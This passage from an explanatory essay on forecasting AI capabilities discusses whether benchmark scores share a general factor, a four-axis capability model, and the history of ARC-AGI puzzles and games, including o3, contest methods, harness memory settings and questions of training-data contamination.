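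Krakauer also subtracted the first component and correlated what was left. Most of these correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces this result. When a component weights five tests about equally, removing it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, so their average correlation has to be close to −0.25 whether or not the skills compete. The positive correlations are more informative. Contest mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), so there may well be narrower groups of skills beneath the general factor.

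### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

These studies measure how strongly scores correlate, but none can establish why. In Epoch AI's essay, Burnham describes two worlds that would explain the correlations equally well. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, improving each of many separate abilities takes completely different work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

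Benchmark scores can share one factor even when the skills they measure are unrelated. Suppose four developers have budgets of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each spends half on training in coding and half on training in translation, and training in one never helps the other. Scores on both tests rise in step with the budget, so they correlate perfectly and the first component explains all of the variance. A single shared ability that grew with the budget would produce the same scores.

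A third skill on which nobody spends anything would make the two worlds distinguishable in the table. It would improve along with the other two skills in the deep world but stay where it was in the contingent world. Once developers noticed the weak score and started paying to improve that skill, though, it would rise with the rest, and the scores would no longer show which world produced them.

Researchers have had a similar debate about human intelligence for more than a century. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests will correlate even without a general ability behind them if each one draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical g, a first component, from the psychological g, a claim about causes.

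Larger models tend to score higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor but at only 0.11 with a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Hardy and colleagues found that the relation between size and the general factor held up across different kinds of models and contributors, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for raw benchmark scores. These results fit the deep world, since model size is a general input, but they also fit a contingent world, since a company that can afford a larger model can usually afford more and better training data in every subject.

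AI's history offers examples of both. AlphaGo, which defeated the best human go players, could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned from ordinary web text and outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world. One reason is that Anthropic's models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where the company had not made the effort it made in coding and other practical work. He finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. But this isn't conclusive either, because a company might buy such data for one industry and find that the model improves in ten others.

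He suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, and checking whether its scores follow general capability. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests count as unusual. Selection is also a problem, because new benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them.

The contingent world resembles the domain-bottleneck view, but it does not imply that lags will last. Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving broadly in either world, though in the contingent one only while investment continues, because each gain has to be paid for separately. A forecast for a lagging skill in that world therefore depends on whether anyone is funding it and how quickly money can buy what it needs. For example, practice environments for office software require programming, while giving a robot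 experience of handling objects takes machines, space and time.

### Four axes instead of one

A statistical model published in September 2026 replaces the ECI's single number with four. Its developers first rebuilt the one-number index and added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. They had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including the ARC-AGI puzzles and a test of visual physics, because on a single scale whoever has the higher number should do better on every test. Ordinary people beat most models on the puzzles but score no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, where the models do well, so no single number for people can fit both results.

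The omission matters because a domain lags only in comparison with people. If people and models share one scale, no domain can lag, and the benchmarks that had to be left out were the ones that contradicted this. Epoch AI's own index avoids the conflict because it does not include people.

With four numbers per test-taker, the modellers could restore the missing benchmarks. They named the four axes after the tests that depend most heavily on each:

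- Fluid intelligence: abstract puzzles, chiefly the first two versions of ARC-AGI, and visual physics.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: questions in chemistry and biology, and research-level mathematics.
- Agentic capabilities: long pieces of work, such as freelance projects and software repairs.
- Legacy question answering: older quizzes that developers no longer run on new models.

The four-axis model predicted withheld scores far better than a single axis did. It is compensatory, meaning that strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. The researchers also tried a non-compensatory model, but the computation did not converge, so the comparison provides little evidence about which kind is right.

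The forecasts extrapolate linearly from the best models' progress over the previous year and a half. In science, models had already passed every human group, though the modellers attribute this more to broad recall than to research ability. On the agentic axis, the best models were reaching the level of skilled generalists in about September 2026 and would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average people and would reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. The modellers made no forecast for the fourth axis because no leading model had scores on the tests that define it.

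These dates depend on very little data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so many gaps, repeated runs of the computation found different axes. The runs agreed only after the modellers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores as well as the other six. In those four, the best models are still below average people on fluid intelligence and about to overtake every human group on the agentic axis.

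The date for domain experts on fluid intelligence is especially doubtful. None of the puzzle scores in the data came from domain experts, so their level on that axis must come largely from the first assumption and from their results on other kinds of test. The method also has not yet been checked by fitting it to older data and comparing its forecasts with later models, so its dates are closer to illustrations than to tested forecasts. The four-axis model still gives good evidence that one number is not enough when the comparison includes people.

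### From a factor to a forecast

A strong general factor is weaker evidence than it seems that a lagging score will rise with general capability, partly because most of these samples mix old models with new ones. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, and that difference alone makes any two tests correlate. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. Two tests with nothing in common except trends of that strength would correlate at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, some of which cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

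Krakauer removed the trend over time by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Models that are ahead of their contemporaries on one test therefore tend to be ahead on the others, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the general factor.

This correction, though, removes the change over time that a forecaster wants to predict. Correlations among models of the same date show whether the company that leads in mathematics also leads on puzzles. A forecaster needs to predict whether next year's models will beat this year's on puzzles, and by how much. The same company could lead on both tests every year while the best mathematics score rose by 20 points a year and the best puzzle score by 2. Measuring the pace of progress on the lagging test requires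 scores from several years, and even those don't establish why progress is slow.

Developers also train for the benchmarks they know the public watches, and their models learn from largely the same internet text. If every company improves its scores on the same ten benchmarks, those scores will correlate more strongly, even if the training helps with nothing else. A popular benchmark's loading on the general factor may therefore be a bad guide to a test that no one has prepared for. It is a better guide to a lagging test once companies compete on that test, but by then they may already be working to supply the missing input.

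When models score near zero on a test, both its difficulty and its loading on the general factor are hard to estimate. The loading is hard to estimate because the scores don't vary enough to correlate with scores on other tests until models start to improve. Before then, a low correlation may only mean that the test is too hard to tell the models apart.

Some domains have no scores. None of the benchmarks named in these studies requires a robot. Most language models have no way to take such a test, and companies seldom test different robots on the same objects in the same rooms. A factor explains 75% of the variance in scores on science questions, programming and mathematics, but its loading for picking up a cup is unknown. It could be high, since a robot has to understand instructions and plan its actions, or low, if most failures come from poor grip. Adding more language models or written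 tests to the data would not help determine which.

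## Why did the first ARC-AGI puzzles resist larger models and then fall in 2024?

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to defeat systems that depend on having seen similar problems, and they did so for more than four years. Language models grew far larger between 2020 and 2024, but their scores on the puzzles hardly changed. In December 2024, a new OpenAI model solved more than three quarters of a test set. Six months earlier, people on both sides of the dispute had made public predictions, which can be checked against this result.

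### A test that nobody can revise for

In one puzzle from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), each example pairs an input grid, containing the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle, with an output grid in which the line continues until it touches the obstacle and then rebounds. The solver sees about three examples and then has to draw the output for a new grid, choosing its height, width and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A solver that got each cell right 99% of the time, independently, would get a typical 90-cell grid entirely right in only 40% of tries.

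Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the object that appears most often. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what Chollet calls core knowledge, meaning the ideas about objects, contact, counting and simple geometry that children acquire by about age four. Each puzzle is meant to follow a different rule, and some of the test puzzles are secret. People find them easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original secret set scored 97% and 98%.

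The puzzles' design follows from Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a task, and he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems can learn the same range of tasks and start with similar built-in knowledge, the more intelligent one needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with training data or hand-written rules. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game using abilities that are also useful for other tasks, but a chess program may have no such abilities.

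This theory implies that training a larger model on more text should improve its skill at many tasks but not make it much better at picking up an unfamiliar rule from three examples. Scores on the puzzles should therefore stay low until someone adds a mechanism for building new solutions. In 2019 Chollet suggested program synthesis, in which a computer generates many candidate programs from a set of basic operations, keeps the ones that turn every example input into the right output, and runs the best of them on the new grid.

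The puzzles may not measure general intelligence. Chollet called his claims for them highly speculative and compared them to the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in computer chess would lead to broader abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that the test may measure only an aptitude for one class of puzzle. This uncertainty does not affect the forecast, which concerns only the scores.

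### Four years of larger models

Chollet and colleagues give these scores for the period before December 2024:

| Year | System | How it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Answered directly | 0% |
| 2020 | Best contest entry | Searched through short programs by brute force | 20% |
| 2023 | Best contest entry | Fine-tuned a language model on each puzzle | 33% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Answered directly | 5% |
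| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answered directly | 14% |
| 2024 | o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model | Reasoned at length, then answered | 18% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with program search | Wrote and tested thousands of programs per puzzle | 43% |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | Fine-tuned a language model on each puzzle | 55.5% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, which may not be equally hard. GPT-3's 0% is from a public set on which GPT-4o later scored 9%, so progress by direct answering was small, but slightly larger than the familiar "0% to 5%" suggests. Chollet and colleagues conclude that progress in general intelligence had stalled from 2020 to early 2024. The scores alone are not enough to establish this, because very low percentages can hide real gains in capability, especially when one wrong cell makes the whole answer count as a failure.

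The GPT-4o results are better evidence that something specific was missing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had the model write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. He ran them on the examples, had GPT-4o debug the most promising failures, and used the programs that reproduced the examples to answer the test. GPT-4o's score rose from 5% to 43% without any change to the model. The bottleneck view predicts this kind of improvement when someone adds a mechanism to an old model, although this mechanism would have been useless with a model that could not write code.

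The puzzles were also less resistant to crude methods than Chollet had intended. In the 2020 contest, no entry solved more than 20% of the secret puzzles, but 49% of them were solved by at least one entry. All the teams involved had used some form of brute-force search, so programs that had learned almost nothing could between them solve about half the set.

### What each side expected in June 2024

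On 11 June 2024, Chollet and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop launched a contest with a prize for the first open solution to reach 85%. The same day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with them, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel argued for larger models, partly as devil's advocate. He said that scores on other benchmarks had crept up as models grew and had then risen steeply, and he asked why the same would not happen on ARC-AGI with the following year's biggest model.

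He also suggested that the format was unfair. Language models received each grid as a string of digits, and people would struggle with that too. Natively multimodal models, which are trained on images from the start, might therefore do much better.

Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, though he did not rule it out. He thought the obstacle was the novelty of the puzzles, and he rejected the argument that it was their format. The grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence, and a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles copes well with slight variations of them. He described a language model as a vast store of small programs from which a prompt retrieves the best match. Enlarging the store produces more matches but does not enable the model to build a program that the store lacks. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter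 by a fixed number of places. He said models could handle shifts of three or five because those are common on the internet, but failed at nine, even though the procedure is the same.

Chollet thought the missing part was test-time adaptation, which means searching, reasoning at length or updating a model while it works on a new problem, instead of answering at once from fixed training. Patel answered that many believers in scale agreed. His friends in the field thought it would be fairly straightforward for developers to add reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning ending in a correct answer, and they expected this to happen within a couple of years. Chollet replied that it was the hard part of the whole problem and "not just a technical detail".

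Both sides expected that models would need some way of thinking through a new problem, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to provide. Knoop expected the puzzles to take years. Chollet said that if a developer succeeded by training a model on millions of similar puzzles, he would still call the result memorisation.

### How the contest entries adapted

Most of the leading 2024 contest entries used test-time training. A team first trains a language model on many ARC-like puzzles. For each new puzzle, the software then fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on that puzzle's examples and altered versions of them. This copy predicts the output grid.

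Several comparisons suggest that test-time adaptation was essential. Chollet and colleagues knew of no system that predicted grids directly with a frozen model and scored above 11%. One contestant records in his notes, *03 State of the art*, that test-time training raised his score from 11 to 33. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on artificial puzzles in which a program-writing system did significantly worse when it had to accept its most likely answer instead of searching.

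The teams also used a lot of domain data, including a collection of 400,000 extra puzzles. According to Chollet, the leading approach had used millions of generated puzzles and still scored only 1–2% without test-time fine-tuning, so data alone was not enough. But nobody seems to have tested the same systems with test-time fine-tuning and without the extra puzzles, so it is hard to say how much fine-tuning would have achieved by itself. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, an essay on the results, calls them "the bitter lesson of ARC", after Richard Sutton's argument that large amounts of data and computation beat built-in knowledge. It argues that using extra data and generating many candidate answers both go against the aims of the test.

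These specialised methods were approaching Chollet's target without using the largest models. By December 2024, a combination of many low-compute contest entries had scored 81% on the secret puzzles.

### What o3 did, and at what cost

The 81% appears near the end of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), in which Chollet reported more surprising scores for o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. OpenAI had invited ARC Prize, the foundation behind the contest, to test a preview of the model. On 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing power.

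Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) at both settings, so the extra computing power went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Each doubling of computing power added about 1.6 percentage points on average, a small gain compared with the jump from o1-preview's 18%.

Chollet thought that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, guided by some model that judges how promising each one is. He treated a chain of reasoning as a program in ordinary language, which o3 both writes and carries out. OpenAI had not published the details, and he made clear that he was guessing. *03 State of the art*, written by a contestant, considers it very likely that OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning alone. This matters for scoring Chollet's theory, because o3 might have learned to try out and discard ideas within one long text, with no separate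 search program.

ARC Prize estimates that o3 cost about $26 a puzzle at the cheaper setting and $4,560 at the expensive one. A person would do the same work for about $5. The o3 estimates are based on the prices of other models and have changed considerably. Willison recorded an initial figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or $17 each, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize later multiplied its estimate for that run by ten, then adopted a lower price for most of its other figures.

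Costs fell quickly afterwards. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a later program-writing system that reached 77.1% for an estimated $2.56 a puzzle, and another, built on xAI's Grok-4, that reached 79.6%. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models had come close to the maximum score by September 2026.

Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, so accuracy is only part of the result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. Judged by efficiency, the o3 preview was a poor puzzle solver even at 87.5%. But Patel had asked about the score, and Chollet had answered in those terms.

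### Did OpenAI train o3 for the puzzles?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. These puzzles are separate from the test puzzles and easier, and Chollet had published them for developers to train on, so *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* goes too far in arguing that using them amounts to training on the test. Three hundred is also far fewer than the millions of puzzles Chollet had warned about, and he later said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ones. OpenAI described the model as fully general and the puzzles as a tiny fraction of its training data.

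Still, people can solve the test without any practice, and ARC Prize had no version of the preview without puzzle training to compare it with. The closest comparison came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to the public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium figure counts seven unanswered puzzles as wrong. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

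OpenAI said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. The released model was also a different model, with less computing power for each answer and further tuning for use as a chatbot. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the fall from 75.7% to 53% does not show how much training on the 300 puzzles had helped. The 53% is still informative because it is about ten times GPT-4o's score and three times o1-preview's, and OpenAI had not prepared the model for the test, although its training data probably included public puzzles from the internet.

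### Scoring the claims

Chollet was right that larger models alone would not solve the puzzles. Multimodal training did not solve them either. GPT-4o could take in images and scored 5%, while the o3 preview succeeded using only text. GPT-4V had also struggled earlier with puzzles shown as pictures.

Chollet was wrong about the date, because a model passed 80% after six months rather than more than a year. He could object that the o3 preview stayed below 80% at the cheaper setting, and that the best o3 available to the public by June 2025 had scored 53%. But he had not mentioned a budget or a public release when Patel asked. He also had not defined a language model, so he could argue that o3 was something new. His forecast left so much open that it can barely be scored, and "pretty skeptical" could mean a probability of 5% or of 25%.

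By the end of the year he was, if anything, more confident. In *ARC Prize 2024*, which describes the position on 5 December, he and his colleagues took the unclaimed grand prize as strong evidence that no solution existed. They estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, at a cost of several million dollars. Fifteen days later o3 exceeded that score for about $456,000.

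Chollet deserves credit for identifying what was missing. The contest entries and o3 succeeded by adapting in some way to each new puzzle. This has remained true. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names that year's main theme as a loop in which a system repeatedly revises its program for a single puzzle. But "adapting" can describe many methods. In June 2024 Chollet had complained that models were frozen when they answered, and had proposed combining them with a search through symbolic programs. O3's parameters, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, were frozen too. In December he acknowledged that o3 differed from his proposal, because it could not check its plans by running them as code and because, he believed, it depended on examples of reasoning written by people.

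Patel's friends had come closer to describing o3. They had expected reinforcement learning on successful reasoning within a couple of years. They had also judged the difficulty more accurately, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources.

Supporters of the general-factor view can therefore argue that a general advance produced the gains, since developers used the same kind of training for mathematics and programming. By the rule set out earlier, a method counts as general only if developers used it without material from the lagging domain. The o3 preview fails that condition because developers trained it on 300 of the puzzles, so the cause of its 87.5% score remains uncertain. The released o3 comes much closer, and its 53% score is good evidence that general reasoning training can greatly raise a lagging score.

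This is consistent with Chollet's diagnosis, since the mechanism he thought was missing was a general one. He had correctly predicted that more of the old training would not help. The general-factor view looks weaker if it claims that the puzzles required a highly capable general model. The Tiny Recursive Model reached 45%, more than the released o3 scored at its low setting. It has 7 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of some language models in the 2024 contest.

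## What did ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 add to the test?

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles on which the Tiny Recursive Model scored only 8% and the public version of o3 scored about 3%. A year later, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small video games in ARC-AGI-3, and the best models again started near zero. Scores on both versions then rose much faster than they had on the original. The low starting scores suggest that each earlier success was narrow, and the fast improvement suggests a growing general ability, but both inferences are less certain than they seem.

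### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids and the few worked examples, but its puzzles more often combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and that every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people. The average tester scored about 60%, though, according to ARC Prize.

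Language models passed that level within sixteen months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, solved 31% at $0.81 a puzzle. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% the same month. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% in ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

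### How the 2025 contest entries worked

Entries to ARC Prize's yearly contest had to cost much less to run. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, solved 24.03% at 20 cents per puzzle. It combined the test-time training used in the 2024 contest with a large set of synthetic puzzles.

Many of the strong systems that year relied on what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. The system proposes a solution, measures how well that solution reproduces the puzzle's examples, and uses the errors to improve the next attempt. In some systems the solution is a program. Jeremy Berman's system wrote its programs in English, while another entrant's system used Python and built up a library of reusable parts.

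Other systems revise a neural network instead. The most extreme was CompressARC, which trains a separate, randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle, with no other data. It solved 20% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model both scored about four fifths lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Both rely almost entirely on test-time adaptation, which Chollet had identified as what AI lacked, so adaptation alone was evidently not enough for ARC-AGI-2. Adaptation helped more when the underlying model was strong. A refinement loop from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, though the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues add that such a loop works only if the model already knows enough about the domain.

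### Had the models trained for the puzzles?

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, the prompts presented each grid as rows of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in the published puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. They could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose or how much it had helped.

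Chollet and colleagues think the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough that practice on one set helps with the other, although recognising the format does not give a model the answers. ARC-AGI material counts as domain data under the scoring rule adopted earlier, so the rise from 3% to above 90% cannot be credited to general capability alone.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues also argued more broadly that reasoning models are reliable in domains that the training data covers well and where answers can be checked. This is a version of the bottleneck view in which the missing inputs are knowledge and feedback. They expected automation to spread as companies paid to supply both. They designed ARC-AGI-3 to require abilities that the earlier puzzles had not tested.

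### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple turn-based games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A model receives a text version of each frame and has to find out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how ARC Prize scores each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

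On ARC-AGI-3, a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score, and later levels count for more. The percentages are not comparable with those on the puzzles, because a model that completed every level but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11%.

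At launch, ARC-AGI-3's human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's later comparisons with people use the median player among those who finished the level. Every game has been solved by at least one person, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

These are the main scores on the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The early ones are as The Decoder and Alberto reported them:

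| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The early and late scores are not strictly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation rewrote its prompt that spring to invite models to carry information forward from one move to the next. It did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have scored slightly higher with the new prompt.

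### What the harness left out

Until September, the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. In ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, OpenAI lets a model keep its earlier reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces old material with a summary, a step it calls compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the games nearly tripled, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

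When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the best score on each harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, tested by OpenAI | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games, tested by ARC Prize | 62.7% | 99.9% |

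These four results come close to the ideal comparison, which would test an old and a new model, each with and without the missing input (here, memory). The newer model and the added memory each helped on their own, as a compensatory model would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the two rows use different games, and Sol did worse on the unpublished ones.

Astra mostly lacked continuity from one move to the next. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the provider's harness, compared with 62.7% on the standard one at maximum effort. The "none" setting should have left little reasoning to preserve, so the gain may have come mainly from a fuller record of the game. Astra could evidently work out the rules, but on the standard harness it had to keep working them out again. For Sol, better memory was not enough, and most of the remaining gap must have had another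 cause.

Memory of this kind is a bottleneck that isn't specific to puzzle games. OpenAI had developed the settings for its ordinary products, so they count as a general method under the scoring rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet making much the same distinction. He accepted settings that are available to all of a company's customers and weren't developed for the test, but ruled out harnesses containing knowledge of the test's format.

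An experiment with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, shows why he cares about the difference. With a human-written harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, since every model gets the same treatment. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general system should cope by writing its own notes. But the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people.

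### How OpenAI and ARC Prize read the result

OpenAI presented 99.9% as the highest result the test could measure. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people would one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real situations often lack. ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra.

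ARC Prize admitted to one wrong prediction, made before the launch, that AI would still need far more actions than people even once AI could win the games. On the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score is still eight times that of Sol, which OpenAI had released only about two months earlier.

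Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize lists 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and 100% for GPT-6.2 a week after that. These scores probably come from harnesses with the companies' own context management, because it would be surprising if three companies had improved that much on the standard harness within eleven weeks.

### Why every version starts near zero

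The low scores at each launch are weak evidence of narrow ability, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models cannot. If models could solve 95 of every 100 puzzles that people find easy, designers who searched for the other five could still build a test on which every model scored zero. A low score at launch shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. Narayanan objected to Moravec's paradox on similar grounds, arguing that researchers had picked the tasks that made the pattern appear.

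Chollet suggested a better indicator in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, the effort designers need to create such tasks indicates how close AI is to AGI. In 2025 a harder set of grid puzzles still brought scores down to near zero, but in 2026 ARC Prize changed the format entirely. This suggests that static grid puzzles that were easy for people but hard for AI had become difficult to find, although ARC Prize also had other reasons to test exploration and planning.

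### Why high scores came sooner each time

o3 passed 75% on the original puzzles about five years after their release. Going by the dates on ARC Prize's *Blog*, models took at most sixteen months to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months to reach 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, or 99.9% with the more generous harness. In July 2026 Alberto remarked that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect models to reach the maximum score on the games by the end of the year. He did not specify a harness, but the forecast was good and, if anything, too cautious.

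The comparison exaggerates the acceleration. Language models were far from solving the first puzzles when Chollet published them in 2019, while ARC Prize made the later versions only slightly too hard for much stronger models. Companies also paid more attention to the puzzles. Few had worked on them before 2024, but four leading developers published ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025.

Growth in general capability may not fully explain the speed either. At 15 ECI points a year, the best models gained about 7 points between March and September 2026. A 7-point gain would raise a score from 0.37% to 62.7% only if the slope in the logistic formula were about 0.9 per point, several times the slopes used in the earlier examples.

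Scores on the games may really rise that steeply with general ability. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score on a level, up to the maximum, and ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If scores don't rise that steeply, something more specific must have improved, such as memory for past moves or practice on similar games.

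There is a serious possibility that practice explains Claude Opus 5's twentyfold gain over Opus 4.8. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out, and has not explained the gain. The article compares this result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less and only tied with two other models. It did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, though he cannot see what data Anthropic used. A couple of games are limited evidence, but Witness is a relevant test because developers could not prepare for it directly.

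Some small models do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to ARC Prize, in November 2026 Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of the puzzles but scored 2.55% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. On the bottleneck view, such models learned grid puzzles from training data, and that skill did not carry over to the games. On the general-factor view, the games require more general capability than small models have so far. If so, small models should start to win them once their overall capability matches that of the leading models of mid-2026, even without training on games.

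## Did the lagging skills that need only a screen catch up?

ARC-AGI tests are artificial by design, and solving coloured grids has little commercial value. In 2023, AI also lagged on three skills that almost any office job uses: operating software through a screen, interpreting images, and remembering something from one week to the next. None of them requires a body, so developers could in principle supply what was missing with code and data alone.

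### METR's comparison of domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time horizon from software to other kinds of work. METR ran almost no new tests. It took nine existing benchmarks, covering science questions, contest mathematics, programming, video, computer use and driving among others, for which it could estimate how long each task takes a person and find public scores for many models. It then fitted this formula:

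chance of success = c + (1 − c) × logistic(b × log₂(h / t))

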